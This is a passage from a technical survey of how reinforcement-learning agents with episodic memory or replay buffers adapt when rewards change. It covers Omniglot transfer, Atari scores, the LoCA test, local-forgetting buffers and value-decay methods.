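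The proof assumes that observations arrive independently and that every action in every state has some minimum chance of appearing. The two-corridor test violates this, since all new experience comes from the left corridor. The method could still choose correctly there by dropping the old records of the left goal once it had enough new ones, keeping the old records of everything else, and planning a route to the right. But if the right goal had also changed, the agent could not detect the change.

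### What the agent has to know in advance

| Approach | Times of change | Amount of change | Which situations are alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel-based planning | No changes allowed | None | A distance that makes rewards and transitions smooth |
| Less weight for old records | Not needed | An upper limit on Δ, to choose the best settings | The same kind of distance, supplied in advance |
| Regular restarts | Needed only to avoid mixed evidence | The number of changes, to choose a good interval | Exact recognition of repeated situations |
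| Separate histories | Known | The largest fraction of entries that can change | Exact recognition of states |

A deployed agent usually has none of this information. It might know when its operator installs new software, but not when a reward drops without notice. It also has no reliable limit on future changes. Domingues and colleagues cite methods that adjust to an unknown amount of change in finite worlds, but leave open how to extend them to continuous ones. As the example with 60 records showed, a rough guess may be good enough.

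A wrong similarity measure is harder to compensate for. If the red and blue rooms share an embedding, an agent that keeps separate histories would treat them as one entry. After the red room's reward drops, the agent could correctly reject the old records but still average the new ones from both rooms. More records would only narrow the confidence interval around that wrong average.

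## Experiments in which the memory holds only current experience

The convergence proofs assume a good measure of similarity but do not show how an agent could get one. Hansen's experiments tested whether a network can learn such a measure on some tasks and then use it on others. In all the experiments described here, including Hansen's, the rewards stored in memory still applied.

### Omniglot Graph World

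Hansen built the tasks from Omniglot, a collection of about 1,600 handwritten characters from real and fictional languages, with 20 drawings of each. Every state in a task has its own character. The agent observes only a drawing of that character, and the drawing can differ from one visit to the next. To use a record, the agent has to recognise that two different drawings show the same character.

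There were three families of tasks, each with two actions per state:

| Family | States | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | One positive reward, which ends the episode |
| Hard ring | 15 | A large penalty that ends the episode, and a small reward that does not |
| Tree | A full binary tree of depth 5 | A penalty at the end of every branch except one |

Within a family, Hansen varied the characters, the positions of the rewards and the effects of the two actions. For each training task, the agent took 1,000 random steps, trained on a batch of 100 of them and moved on to another task. Hansen trained the agent on one family and tested it on the other two, using characters the network had never seen.

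During the tests, Hansen froze the network's weights and filled the store with five samples from each state of the new task. Hansen reports that drawing samples at random from a buffer worked about as well. The comparison agent, a deep Q-network with the same image-processing layers, trained on 1,000 batches from a first task and then on 1,000 from a new one. Hansen trained five copies of each agent from different random starting weights, ran five transfers with each copy and averaged the results.

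Deep Episodic Value Iteration immediately performed well on the new tasks. The deep Q-network gained very little from its earlier training and needed about as many samples as a network starting from random weights. Hansen presents the results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

The experiment shows that a frozen encoder can recognise unfamiliar characters well enough for planning to work in an unfamiliar layout. This is an achievement because the agent has to carry rewards back through several states that it can identify only from drawings. But Hansen made one part of the problem easier by defining states the same way in every task. Two drawings belonged to the same state exactly when they showed the same character, so the encoder never had to revise what it had learned about which drawings belong together.

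The comparison also does not isolate the benefit of the memory, because Deep Episodic Value Iteration trained on many tasks and the deep Q-network trained on only one before each transfer. A deep Q-network also has no input that identifies the current task, so it would have needed retraining even if it had trained on many. Hansen did not test a network trained on many tasks to adapt to the rewards it has just received, which would have been a stronger rival.

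The experiment also did not test a reward change with old records still in the store. With the printed softmax formula and the same number of records for each state, the correct state's records get at most 23 per cent of the weight in a ten-state ring. If records from an unrelated ten-state task had stayed in the store, that maximum would have fallen to 13 per cent. When rewards change in a familiar environment, the old records are even harder to exclude, because they show the same characters as the new ones.

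Random exploration and equal numbers of samples also gave the agent much better coverage than it would probably get in ordinary use. An agent that follows its own choices may visit some states hundreds of times and others never. In a large environment, nobody could supply five samples of every state, and Hansen acknowledged that it was unclear how well the method would scale to realistic problems.

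Hansen proposed a much harder test, in which an agent that has learned to win an Atari game must try to lose it. The screens and controls stay the same, but the rewards are reversed. People can do this easily. Hansen expected Deep Episodic Value Iteration to manage it "within the immediate future" but left the test to later work.

### Fast learning on Atari

The best-known results for episodic control also come from Atari games with fixed rewards. Pritzel and colleagues tested Neural Episodic Control on 57 games in 2017 and reported *human-normalised scores*:

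score = (agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A score of 0 per cent is as good as random play, and 100 per cent is as good as the human player. These are the medians across the games:

| Frames of play | Neural Episodic Control | Model-Free Episodic Control | Deep Q-network | Prioritised replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million (about 5 hours) | 16.7% | 12.8% | −0.7% | −2.4% |
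| 10 million (about 46 hours) | 54.6% | 45.4% | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| 40 million (about 185 hours) | 83.3% | 61.9% | 52.7% | 89.0% |

Prioritised replay is a version of the deep Q-network that trains more often on the most informative steps. It was no better than random play after 1 million frames, but overtook Neural Episodic Control by 40 million. Episodic control does worse on mean scores, which a few very high-scoring games can dominate. At 40 million frames, the mean was 145 per cent for Neural Episodic Control, 151 per cent for the deep Q-network and 332 per cent for prioritised replay.

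Some of Neural Episodic Control's early lead came from using the games' full rewards rather than from its memory. The deep Q-networks limited every reward to between −1 and 1 to keep training stable, which made large and small rewards look alike. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents with this limit mostly collected small rewards, while Neural Episodic Control learned to pick up the item that lets it attack its enemies for far more points. But it also learned much faster in Pong and Boxing, where the limit makes no difference. Pritzel and colleagues suspected that the speed came from a combination of the memory, the 100-step returns and the trained embedding.

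Learning quickly under fixed rewards does not show that an agent can adapt to changed ones, because the rewards it remembers never become wrong. A stored value can still become outdated, but only because the agent has since learned to play better. Model-Free Episodic Control was well ahead of the deep Q-networks early on, even though its rule of keeping the highest return can prevent it from adapting when a reward falls.

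A high score can also depend on details of one version of a game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of trained agent on altered Atari games. Most of the changes made the games easier. In one version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents did worse in this version because they had learned to judge the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

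Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people play 15 of the games, each with one variation. People's scores rose on 13 of them, while the scores of IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best, fell by more than half on 10.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because they could learn during the 15 minutes they played each variation, whereas the agents received no further training. None of the agents had an episodic memory, and most variations changed how a game looked or worked rather than what it rewarded. The study is therefore good evidence that an agent's score in a fixed game is a poor predictor of its score in an altered one, but it does not show whether episodic memory would have helped.

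Episodic control has since lost its lead in learning speed as well. The usual test is now Atari 100k, which *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes as 26 games with 100,000 interactions, or 400,000 frames, in each. That is about two hours of play per game. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) lists a median of 92 per cent for Bigger, Better, Faster (BBF), a large value network from 2023. Neural Episodic Control had a median of 16.7 per cent after more than twice as much play. The figures are only roughly comparable, because the 26 games exclude those that require advanced exploration or memory.

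Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox improved BBF by averaging the estimates of five networks (*Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, November 2026). This raised the *interquartile mean*, the average of the middle half of all scores, from 84 to 96 per cent, but took about eight times as much computation. Both the ensemble and the BBF agent it was compared with trained less intensively than the original BBF, whose published figure is 104.5 per cent.

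Feigenbaum and colleagues also point to strong results from DreamerV3 and EfficientZero V2, two newer agents that learn a model of the game. These agents choose actions with trained networks or by searching the learned model, not by looking up single past experiences. *Learning From Failures* (2026) reports that researchers still use episodic memory to help train value networks and robot controllers, and describes efficient retrieval as a key bottleneck.

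The newer scores provide no more evidence about how agents adapt to changed rewards than the old ones did. Chen and colleagues note that agents train and are tested on the same game layouts.

### Recalling what worked when a task returns

An agent may also meet a task it has solved before. In *Been There, Done That*, Ritter, Wang and colleagues (2018) built an agent that recognises such a task by a cue and recalls what it learned.

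The experiments started with *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a network trains on many related tasks until it can learn a new one without changing its weights. The network receives its recent actions and rewards as input and keeps a running summary of them, called the *cell state*. In a game with several levers, for example, the cell state comes to reflect which lever gives the most reward. The usual method resets the cell state at the end of the task, so the agent loses what it learned.

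Ritter and colleagues saved the cell state in an episodic memory, together with an embedding of the cue. Each record therefore holds a summary of what the agent had worked out, not a return or a single step. At every step, the agent finds the record with the most similar cue and adds its contents to the current cell state:

new state = i · input + f · previous state + r · recalled state

The *gates* i, f and r are lists of numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of each part gets through. During training, the network learns how to set them.

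In the simplest experiment, the agent chose among ten levers. One paid out 90 per cent of the time and the others 10 per cent. The cue, a ten-digit binary code, indicated which lever was the good one, but the agent had to discover the connection. It had ten pulls per episode and saw each code in ten episodes. An agent that pulls at random wins 18 per cent of the time, whereas one that remembers the good lever can win 90 per cent.

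The agent with the memory earned far more reward than the same network without it, even when the plain network received the code as an input. In another version, the cues were Omniglot characters. The agent saw a new drawing of the character each time, and a pretrained encoder turned the drawings into embeddings. When a character first appeared, the agent did about as well as standard algorithms for such problems, and it wasted fewer pulls each time the character reappeared. Its weights were frozen during these tests, so the improvement came from the memory.

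The method also worked in a navigation task, where a code indicated the location of a hidden goal in a grid of 16 squares. The agent explored when it first saw a code. In the sample paths that Ritter and colleagues show, it took a shortest route to the goal when it saw the code a second time.

In all these experiments, a cue's meaning stayed the same for as long as records of it were in memory. Ritter and colleagues reshuffled the cues from time to time to stop the network from storing their meanings in its weights, but they cleared the memory each time.

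Suppose instead that a familiar code appears after the good lever has changed. The agent recalls that lever 3 is good and pulls it. The pull fails 10 per cent of the time if lever 3 is still the good one and 90 per cent of the time if it is not, so each failure multiplies the odds that the memory is out of date by nine. An agent that initially put the chance of a change at 1 per cent should raise it to 45 per cent after two failures and 88 per cent after three. But an agent that considers a change impossible should attribute every failure to bad luck.

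Training did not prepare the network for such a change, so it may well keep pulling lever 3. It might also recover, since it learned to continue unfinished searches and could respond to the failures as if this search were unfinished. Recovery would be harder because the agent retrieves the old summary at every step, and only the gate can keep it out.

There is little evidence that the gate could do this. In a two-stage task, Ritter and colleagues found that the gate opened wider when recalled information was useful. But its average value was 0.365 before the agent's correct choices and 0.358 before its wrong ones, a reliable but tiny difference.

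Suppose the agent finds the new lever and saves a new record. With drawings as cues, the memory might then hold nine old records of the character and one new one. The agent retrieves only the nearest record, so if all ten are equally likely to be nearest, it recalls the outdated lever nine times out of ten. An agent that averages its records would instead get a mixture of the old and new answers.

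A companion paper, *Episodic Control as Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018), describes the two-stage task in more detail. The agent chooses one of two actions, each of which usually leads to a different place. One place gives a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and on each trial there is a 10 per cent chance that these probabilities swap. In the second half of each session, the agent sees a cue from an earlier trial. If it reaches the same place as on that trial, it is certain to get the same reward, so the old record is correct even if the probabilities have swapped since.

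The agent learned to combine the recalled reward with its knowledge of where each action usually leads. When there was no cue, it relied on recent outcomes, which let it adapt to the unannounced swaps. Meta-training can therefore teach a network to adapt to changing rewards if the training tasks include such changes. Training with cues that sometimes change their meaning might also teach it when not to rely on a recalled summary, but Ritter and colleagues did not try this. People face the same difficulty, and the companion paper cites experiments in which reminders of past events influenced people's choices "both for good and for ill".

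### How a transformer uses stored experience

Ritter and colleagues inferred from the agent's choices that it had learned to plan. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) examined the internal workings of a different network and found that it solved navigation tasks without planning in the usual sense.

Fang and Rajan trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Its input was a list of recorded steps, each with a state, an action, the next state and a reward, followed by the agent's current state. The list works as a transition store, which the network reads through *attention*, a trained mechanism that determines how much each earlier input contributes to a calculation. During training, the network learned to output the best action in many tasks. Fang and Rajan then froze its weights and gave it records from new tasks, in which unfamiliar lists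 of numbers represented the states.

One set of tasks used a grid of 25 squares with a reward on one of them. The other used mazes shaped like branching trees, with up to 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch. In the grid, the network came close to the best possible return once its records included one visit to the reward, even when it started at least six steps away. In the mazes, it needed a few visits. The grid result is one-shot adaptation in the sense that one reward was enough, but the records could also include a couple of hundred steps without a reward.

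Two Q-learning agents, one with a table and one with a neural network, trained on the same records until their estimates settled, but both did worse overall than the transformer. Fang and Rajan had expected a large gap, because the transformer had been trained on similar tasks and the Q-learners had not. When the transformer's records showed only a roundabout route to the reward, it still took the shortest route in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

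A planner that works out a route at the moment of choice needs records of the places along the way. When Fang and Rajan blocked the network's access to those records at that moment, its decisions were just as good. It relied mainly on records from near its current position and near the reward. It did not seem to rely on stored values either. In the mazes, Fang and Rajan could recover accurate values from its activity only for places within two or three steps of the reward.

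The network does much of its computation while it reads the records. In the grid, it estimates the position of each recorded state, calculates the direction from the current square to the reward and moves that way. In the mazes, it marks the records that lie on the path between the entrance and the reward. If the current place has no marked record, the network goes back towards the entrance. This is usually right, because going deeper is the best move in only six of the 127 places.

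The network's memory thus holds conclusions as well as observations, and a reward change could make both out of date. If the reward moved to another branch, the marks would still show the path to the old branch. In this type of transformer, each record can draw only on earlier records, so records of the move could not correct marks made before it. The network would have to learn to give priority to newer marks. Deep Episodic Value Iteration avoids this problem by recalculating its plan from the stored steps for every decision, although it still averages old rewards with new ones.

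Fang and Rajan kept the reward in one place throughout each task, so they did not test how the network responds when the reward moves. The network's records came from a random walk, with a few rules that made it resemble an animal's movements, so the network did not choose where to explore. For each type of task, they analysed the best of several trained networks, and even that one sometimes performed erratically in the grid.

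The shortcuts also depend on the grids all having the same open layout in training and testing, so the network could learn their geometry in its weights. Moving toward the reward always works in an open grid. If a wall blocked the way, the same strategy could send the agent into it, even if all the agent's records dated from after the wall was built.

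## Experiments in which rewards change and old experience remains

The standard test of whether an agent can cope with an unannounced drop in reward is *reward revaluation*, which comes from experiments on people and animals. Participants first learn a short sequence of choices. They then see new rewards at the end of the sequence only, and finally return to the first choice. They have not made that choice since the rewards changed, so to choose well they must combine an old memory of where each option leads with a new memory of the reward.

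### Reward revaluation in people

Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018), in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, asked 24 people to play a thief looking for money in a building. From the main room they went left or right, and in the next room they chose one of two cash registers. Each game had three phases:

1. **Learning.** The players explored the whole building.
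2. **Relearning.** They started directly in the left or right room and never saw the main room. In two of the four games, the rewards changed so that the other side of the building became the better one.
3. **Test.** They chose left or right in the main room four times, without finding out what they had earned.

In the games with changed rewards, players switched to the newly better side significantly more often than chance. In the control games they did not switch, even when the payments varied randomly around a constant average, so surprise alone was not enough to change their choice.

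The participants played in a brain scanner, and the relearning phase included three 30-second rests. The main room was marked by a face and the other two rooms by scenes, or the other way round. This let Momennejad and colleagues look for signs that a resting player's brain was reactivating its memory of the main room, whose type of picture had not appeared since the learning phase. In the games with changed rewards, players with more of this activity switched more (a rank correlation of 0.54). The control games showed no such relationship (−0.13). Momennejad and colleagues interpret the activity as *replay*, in which the brain connects old memories with the new reward before the next choice. They took the idea from Dyna, a family of algorithms that train on remembered or simulated steps between real ones.

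A correlation across 24 people does not prove that replay caused the switch. The instructions also told the players that the best choices might change and that they should watch for this. The artificial agents in the next experiments had no such warning.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In 2020, a group at Microsoft and the Mila institute in Montreal turned this design into the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test for artificial agents. The two-corridor building is a small version of that test. It has the same rewards, and its left corridor is the zone around the altered goal that the agent cannot leave.

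After the phase in that zone, van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, let the agent train in the whole environment and measured how much extra training it needed:

LoCA regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × (training steps between evaluations)

Here fᵢ is the share of episodes in evaluation i that ended at the better goal. An agent that chooses correctly from the first evaluation has a regret of 0. These are the results on a grid of 25 by 4 squares, averaged over ten runs:

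| Method | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after learning the old task and seeing the local change |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |
| Sarsa(λ), which learns values without a model | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Learned model, values updated only for the current state | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Learned model, full value iteration | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with five times as many states to learn | 32,980 | 0 |

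In the last row, van Seijen and colleagues added an irrelevant variable to the state, which slowed the planner's learning until it was no faster than Sarsa(λ)'s. The planner still adapted immediately when the rewards changed, so slow learning does not necessarily mean poor adaptation.

MuZero, which learns a model of a game and searches it for good moves, had excellent scores on Atari at the time. Van Seijen and colleagues tested it on a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it did not adapt effectively when the rewards changed. Wan and colleagues think this is partly because MuZero updates its values only for states on the paths it has visited. After the change, those paths all lie near the altered goal.

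Wan and colleagues also simplified the test by dropping the final training phase. In their version, the agent can take as long as it needs to get close to the best return while confined to the zone around the altered goal, so it can pass without one-shot adaptation.

Only one of their three simple planners adapted, although the differences between them were small. It updated the values of randomly chosen states, so the lower reward gradually affected its values across the whole grid. The second updated only the current state and never revised its values outside the zone. The third used a model that predicted two steps ahead. Because the outcome of two steps depends on the agent's choices, the model still reflected the old policy of heading for the first goal. The two planners that failed to adapt earned even less than Sarsa(λ), which kept walking to the first goal and collected 1. They mostly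 moved back and forth between the goals and collected nothing.

### Keeping the old data or clearing it

PlaNet (2019) and DreamerV2 (2020) each learn a *world model*, a neural network that predicts the agent's future observations and rewards. PlaNet uses the model to search for good actions each time it acts, and DreamerV2 uses the model's predictions to train a policy. Both train the model on random samples from a large replay buffer.

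Wan and colleagues tested the agents on a simulated arm made of two connected bars, which the agent sees only as a small colour image. The agent earns a reward for every moment the arm's tip spends on one of two targets. In one version, the agents kept their buffers when the reward changed. In the other, the researchers cleared the buffers when the reward changed and refilled them with 50 episodes of random movement. The agents failed in both versions, for different reasons.

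In Wan and colleagues' experiment, DreamerV2's model overestimated the reward at the altered target while the old data remained in the buffer, even after the agent could move everywhere again. Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) later replicated the experiment in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*. The model predicted a reward of about 2.5 at that target, halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1. Because the other target's reward was only 2, planning with the model leads to the wrong target.

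When the buffer was cleared, the model learned the correct reward of 1 but lost its predictions for everywhere else. All the new data came from the zone around the altered target, and training a neural network on one region overwrites what it learned about others.

Together, these two failures make up the interference-forgetting dilemma. Clearing the buffer didn't help, even though the researchers cleared it at exactly the right moment, which an agent could not do without a signal that the rewards had changed.

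The forgetting comes from the neural network. Wan and colleagues built a version of Dyna with a linear model whose features each respond to only a small region of states, so learning in one region hardly affects the others. This version learned online, without a buffer of old rewards, and adapted quickly on Mountain Car even when they added randomness to the car's movements. When they replaced the linear model with a neural network, no buffer size they tried solved the problem, and neither did drawing half of each training batch from steps that had earned a reward.

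### Deleting only the old records nearby

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues' solution is to delete old records only where new ones arrive. Their *local-forgetting* buffer needs a measure of which states are near each other, and it learns one from movement:

1. The agent moves at random for 25,000 to 100,000 steps.
2. An encoder f trains on these steps so that states one action apart get similar embeddings. The researchers then freeze it.
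3. When the agent takes a new step, it looks for stored records whose starting states are less than a threshold distance D away from the new one.
4. If there are already N or more such records, it deletes the oldest of them.
5. It adds the new record and continues to train its world model on random samples from the buffer.

The encoder's loss, added up over the training examples, is

‖f(s) − f(s′)‖² + (β − Σ ‖f(s) − f(s̄)‖²)²

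where s′ is one action away from s, and the sum runs over randomly chosen other states s̄. The first term pulls neighbours together. The second pushes the other states away until their squared distances add up to β, which stops the encoder from giving every state the same embedding. With 128 other states and β = 10, as on Mountain Car, a random state should end up roughly 0.28 away. The threshold there was 0.005, so only very close states counted as neighbours.

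PlaNet and DreamerV2 train on unbroken sequences, so deleting individual records would leave gaps. Their version keeps those records in the sequence but blanks out their rewards, and training ignores the blanks.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues ran the test ten times on each of four tasks: Mountain Car, an 8-by-8 grid that the agent sees as an image, the two-bar arm, and a version of the arm task in which the targets move to new positions every episode. They used a deep version of Dyna on the first two tasks and DreamerV2 on both arm tasks. They also tested PlaNet on the arm task with fixed targets. With the local-forgetting buffer, every agent got close to the best return after the change, and DreamerV2's prediction for the altered target fell to about 1 without losing the other target. With ordinary buffers, which delete the oldest record overall, no agent stayed close to the best return.

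The buffer also needed far fewer records. On Mountain Car it held about 30,000 at the end, compared with 4.5 million for the best ordinary buffer. On the grid it held 25,600, or 100 for each of the 256 states, counting the direction the agent faces as part of the state.

On the grid, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers did well for a while after the change and then got worse. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of old records. But the larger of these buffers could hold all 1.8 million steps, so a different cause seems more likely there. As new records from the small zone piled up, the older ones made up a shrinking share of each random training sample, so the network rarely trained on them and benefited little from those that were still valid. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* treats this skew as a separate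 problem from interference and forgetting.

The agents adapted slowly, training for between 500,000 and 3.5 million more steps after the change, depending on the task. The results show that deep agents can adapt to a local change without being told about it, but not that they can do so after a few observations.

### When the distance is wrong

Local forgetting works only if the agent finds the right neighbours of each new record. The agent misses stale records and keeps them if the threshold is too small or the encoder places two views of the same room far apart, and it deletes valid records of other places if the threshold is too large.

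In the two-corridor building, the start room is one action away from the left corridor, so training moves their embeddings closer together. If both fell within the threshold, records from the agent's repeated visits to the corridor would replace its records of the start room, including the ones that show where the right-hand door leads. The agent would then have the correct reward for the left goal but no known route to the right one.

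The rule also compares only starting states, not actions, so in a room with two doors, new records of going left can delete the last record of going right. A network may still retain information about the right-hand door from earlier training, but an agent that plans directly from its records would lose it.

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues varied the threshold on the grid and on the arm task with moving targets, and small values led to successful adaptation in both. On Mountain Car, the trained distance worked as well as one they had written by hand from the car's position and speed. They did not test a deliberately distorted distance. The conditions were also favourable, since random movement was enough to explore each task and only the rewards changed. Because the encoder learns from movement, changing the rewards does not make its distances wrong, but adding a wall does, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi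 and colleagues note that the encoder would then have to keep learning.

In *Partial Models*, the agent instead groups states with similar rewards after some initial exploration, and gives each group its own buffer and model. In a version for larger problems, the groups share one network with separate outputs. When a classifier detects a reward unlike any seen so far, the agent identifies the group in which it occurred, clears the stale records from that group's buffer and retrains only that group's model. The other groups keep their data and predictions.

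With this method, deep Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer adapted on the LoCA test. The paper also introduces two harder versions of the test, one in which rewards vary randomly around their averages and one in which the zone around the altered goal also becomes slippery.

Grouping by reward suits a test in which the goals start at 4 and 2. If both had started at 2, they could have ended up in the same group, and a drop at one would have led the agent to clear its valid records of the other. This is the same weakness as value aliasing, except that it affects what the agent deletes. The detector could also miss a change to a familiar reward. If the left goal dropped from 4 to 2, for example, the reward of 2 would not look unusual in itself.

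### How current the evidence is

The failures of MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 may not carry over to newer agents. But *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (October 2026) still relies on Wan and colleagues' results for PlaNet and DreamerV2 when it discusses this kind of adaptation. There seems to be no published LoCA result for a more recent world-model agent in its original form. DreamerV3 also trains on a replay buffer, so it could well face the same dilemma, but this is a prediction.

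The 2026 paper also notes that the test is narrow, since it involves a single local change in reward and the environment resets after every episode. Passing it is weak evidence that an agent could keep revising its knowledge through a long series of different changes.

The agents in these experiments use their buffers only to train networks. Neither *Partial Models* nor the LoCA studies by van Seijen, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and their colleagues report results for an episodic-control agent.

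An agent that plans directly from a transition store should face only half of the dilemma. Its old records of the right goal stay accurate without rehearsal, because training on the left corridor cannot overwrite them. Stale records would still interfere, but local forgetting could limit the damage. Suppose the agent keeps at most nine records of the left goal, all initially 4, and each new record of 1 replaces the oldest. After n replacements the average is 4 − n/3, which falls below 2 at the seventh replacement. Without deletion, the agent needed 19 new records. With a limit of one record, it would need only one new record, but a single unlucky reward could mislead it.

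### Letting old values fade

An agent can also forget by weakening its value estimates instead of deleting records. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, took this idea from models of how rodents choose in changing conditions. Alongside its normal learning, the agent keeps picking random states, whether or not it has visited them recently, and moves their values slightly towards a baseline b:

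Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) · Q(s, a) + η · b

The forgetting rate η is small, for example 0.015. If the agent never returns to a state, that state's value eventually settles at b. In a deep network, the same rule becomes an extra term in the training loss.

Störck and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a value that has gone τ steps without a normal update but has faded at every one of them:

error ≤ (1 − (1 − η)^τ) · |Q* − b| + (1 − η)^τ · (|ε| + Δτ)

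Q* is the current correct value, ε is the error at the last normal update, and Δ is the most the correct value can change per step. The first term is the error from forgetting, which grows with time, and the second is the error from remembering. Forgetting lowers the limit only if the baseline is closer to Q* than the old estimate is guaranteed to be.

In the start room of the two-corridor building, one stored value is outdated and the other is still correct. Going left has a stored value of 4 but a correct value of 1, so fading it to the baseline of 0 would reduce the error. Going right has a stored value of 2, which is still correct, so fading can only make it less accurate. The agent cannot tell which value is outdated, so it fades both.

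Fading alone would not make the agent turn right. After ten rounds with η = 0.1 and a baseline of 0, the values are about 1.39 for left and 0.70 for right, and left stays ahead however long the fading continues. Even if the agent then goes left and learns that this is worth 1, it still prefers left. A high baseline works better. With b = 4, the value of going right would rise to about 3.3 while the agent kept going left for 1, and it would soon try the right door. Störck and colleagues describe this use of the method as a way to encourage exploration.

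They tested the method in six environments, with ten runs each. In three, the physics changed gradually, for example as a car's engine lost power. In the other three, the rewards switched without any signal. Two of these are versions of a lunar landing game with two landing pads, where the correct pad changes. In the third, ChooseBox, the agent must pick up one of two boxes, and the boxes swap roles three times. These are the average returns in the three environments with changing rewards:

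| Method | Lander, separate actions | Lander, continuous actions | ChooseBox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | −280.6 | −25.7 | 0.7 |
| With value decay | 14.3 | −0.3 | 1.6 |
| With regular network resets | 1.8 | −4.1 | 0.4 |
| PPO, which trains only on fresh experience | 24.1 | −0.2 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the original agent in all six environments. Its average rank among the six methods was 2.0, ahead of PPO's 2.3, but the difference was not statistically significant. PPO, which does not learn from old data, did slightly better on both landing tasks but failed to learn ChooseBox at all.

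When Störck and colleagues held the environments constant, value decay still helped in all of them except ChooseBox, so some of the improvement did not come from adapting to change. ChooseBox therefore gives the clearest evidence that forgetting helped the agent adapt, but the average return there was only 1.6, and picking the correct box quickly earns close to 10. All these agents could also experience the new rewards for themselves, which the LoCA test does not allow.

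The method needs a way to generate random valid states. For ChooseBox the researchers could list all 2,016 states, but nobody can list all valid camera images.

### Forgetting in a memory that the agent consults

Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards studied forgetting in an agent that looks up its records when it acts. The agent searched for a reward in four mazes of 20 by 20 squares, starting each of 5,000 episodes at a random place. It received 10 points for reaching the reward and lost 0.01 for every other step, and each episode lasted at most 250 steps. Its memory held one entry per location, which recorded the latest return for each action. The agent found the entry most similar to its current location and favoured the actions with higher returns.

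When the agent's memory could hold every location, the way it represented places made no difference. Yalnizyan-Carson and Richards then limited the memory, so that the agent had to overwrite the least recently updated entry. If nearby places had similar representations, the agent did best in most mazes when its memory could hold only 60 to 70 per cent of locations. If the representations were unrelated, any limit made the agent do worse, and when its memory could hold 25 per cent of locations, it did little better than moving at random.

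The agent benefited because, when a square's entry was missing, it used a neighbouring square's entry. It therefore chose similar directions in adjacent squares, and its paths became a little shorter. The benefit disappeared when the agent deleted entries at random instead of deleting the oldest. Deleting the oldest preserved the entries for squares near the reward and in narrow passages, because the agent updated those often.

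The reward stayed in the same place, so the outdated entries in this study came from the agent's earlier, less efficient routes. How well deleting the oldest entry would handle a changed reward depends on what counts as a new entry. In the two-corridor building, an agent with one entry per location could revisit the left corridor indefinitely without losing its entry for the right one. If every visit created a new entry, as usually happens with camera images, deleting the oldest would eventually remove everything the agent knew about the right corridor.

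This agent stores the latest return rather than the highest, so a single trip from the start room to the left goal would correct the value from 4 to 1. But like other agents that store values, it would have to make that trip before the value changed.

### Learning how long a record stays true

*When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* comes closest to testing an agent that plans from old and new records while its goal moves. Every day the agent leaves home and looks for food on a 15-by-15 grid, where barriers block up to 30 per cent of the squares. It sees only adjacent squares and tracks its position by counting its moves.

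For each square it has seen, the agent stores what was there and on which day. It also learns how reliable records of each age are. If a tenth of the barriers move every night, it finds that yesterday's record of a barrier is right about 90 per cent of the time. To plan, it draws a likely map from these probabilities and searches for a route. If an unexpected barrier blocks the way, it plans again. When it has no idea where the food is, it heads for the squares it has visited least that day.

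In the main experiment, the food stayed in one corner, a tenth of the barriers moved each day, and 2 per cent of the agent's moves went astray. Averaged over 20 days in each of 50 environments, the agent needed 80 steps to reach the food. An agent that followed the smell of the food and moved at random when it got stuck needed 200, and one with a perfect map needed 15.5. The initial search accounted for much of the 80-step average, which fell to 50 steps when the first day or so was excluded. When the researchers stopped the agent from updating its memory after day 10, it got worse again as the barriers continued to move.

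They then moved the food between corners. In this version, every move went as intended. The table shows the average steps per day over the last 10 of 30 days. The smell-following agent needed about 160 steps in every case.

| Days of records kept | Two corners in turn | Two corners at random | Four corners in turn | Four corners at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 124 | 182 | 179 |
| 2 | 28 | 81 | 192 | 165 |
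| 5 | 35 | 59 | 33 | 159 |
| 10 | 30 | 55 | 41 | 129 |

When the food alternates between two corners, it is always where it was two days ago. An agent that keeps only the latest record goes to the wrong corner every day. With two days of records, it can learn to follow the older one. When the food rotates through four corners, the agent needs at least four days of records, which explains the sharp improvement between two and five days. A rule that deletes or discounts old records would do badly here, because a record that is wrong today becomes right again later.

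This is good evidence that an agent can use a memory that contains outdated records, if the records are dated and the agent learns what their age implies. It is a weaker test than LoCA in one respect, because the agent learns about a move by walking to the food and does not have to revise its choices in places it has not revisited.

The agent also did not have to learn which situations are alike, because each record was labelled with a position on the grid. When more of its moves went astray, it lost track of its position and recorded what it saw under the wrong squares. Its advantage shrank as these errors became more frequent, and eventually the smell-following agent overtook it. Errors in its estimated position could do more harm on larger grids, because they add up over a longer journey. Without such errors, the remembering agent's lead grew with the size of the grid, until the smell-following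 agent needed more than 30 times as many steps.

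## Benchmarks of language-model agents that score their memories

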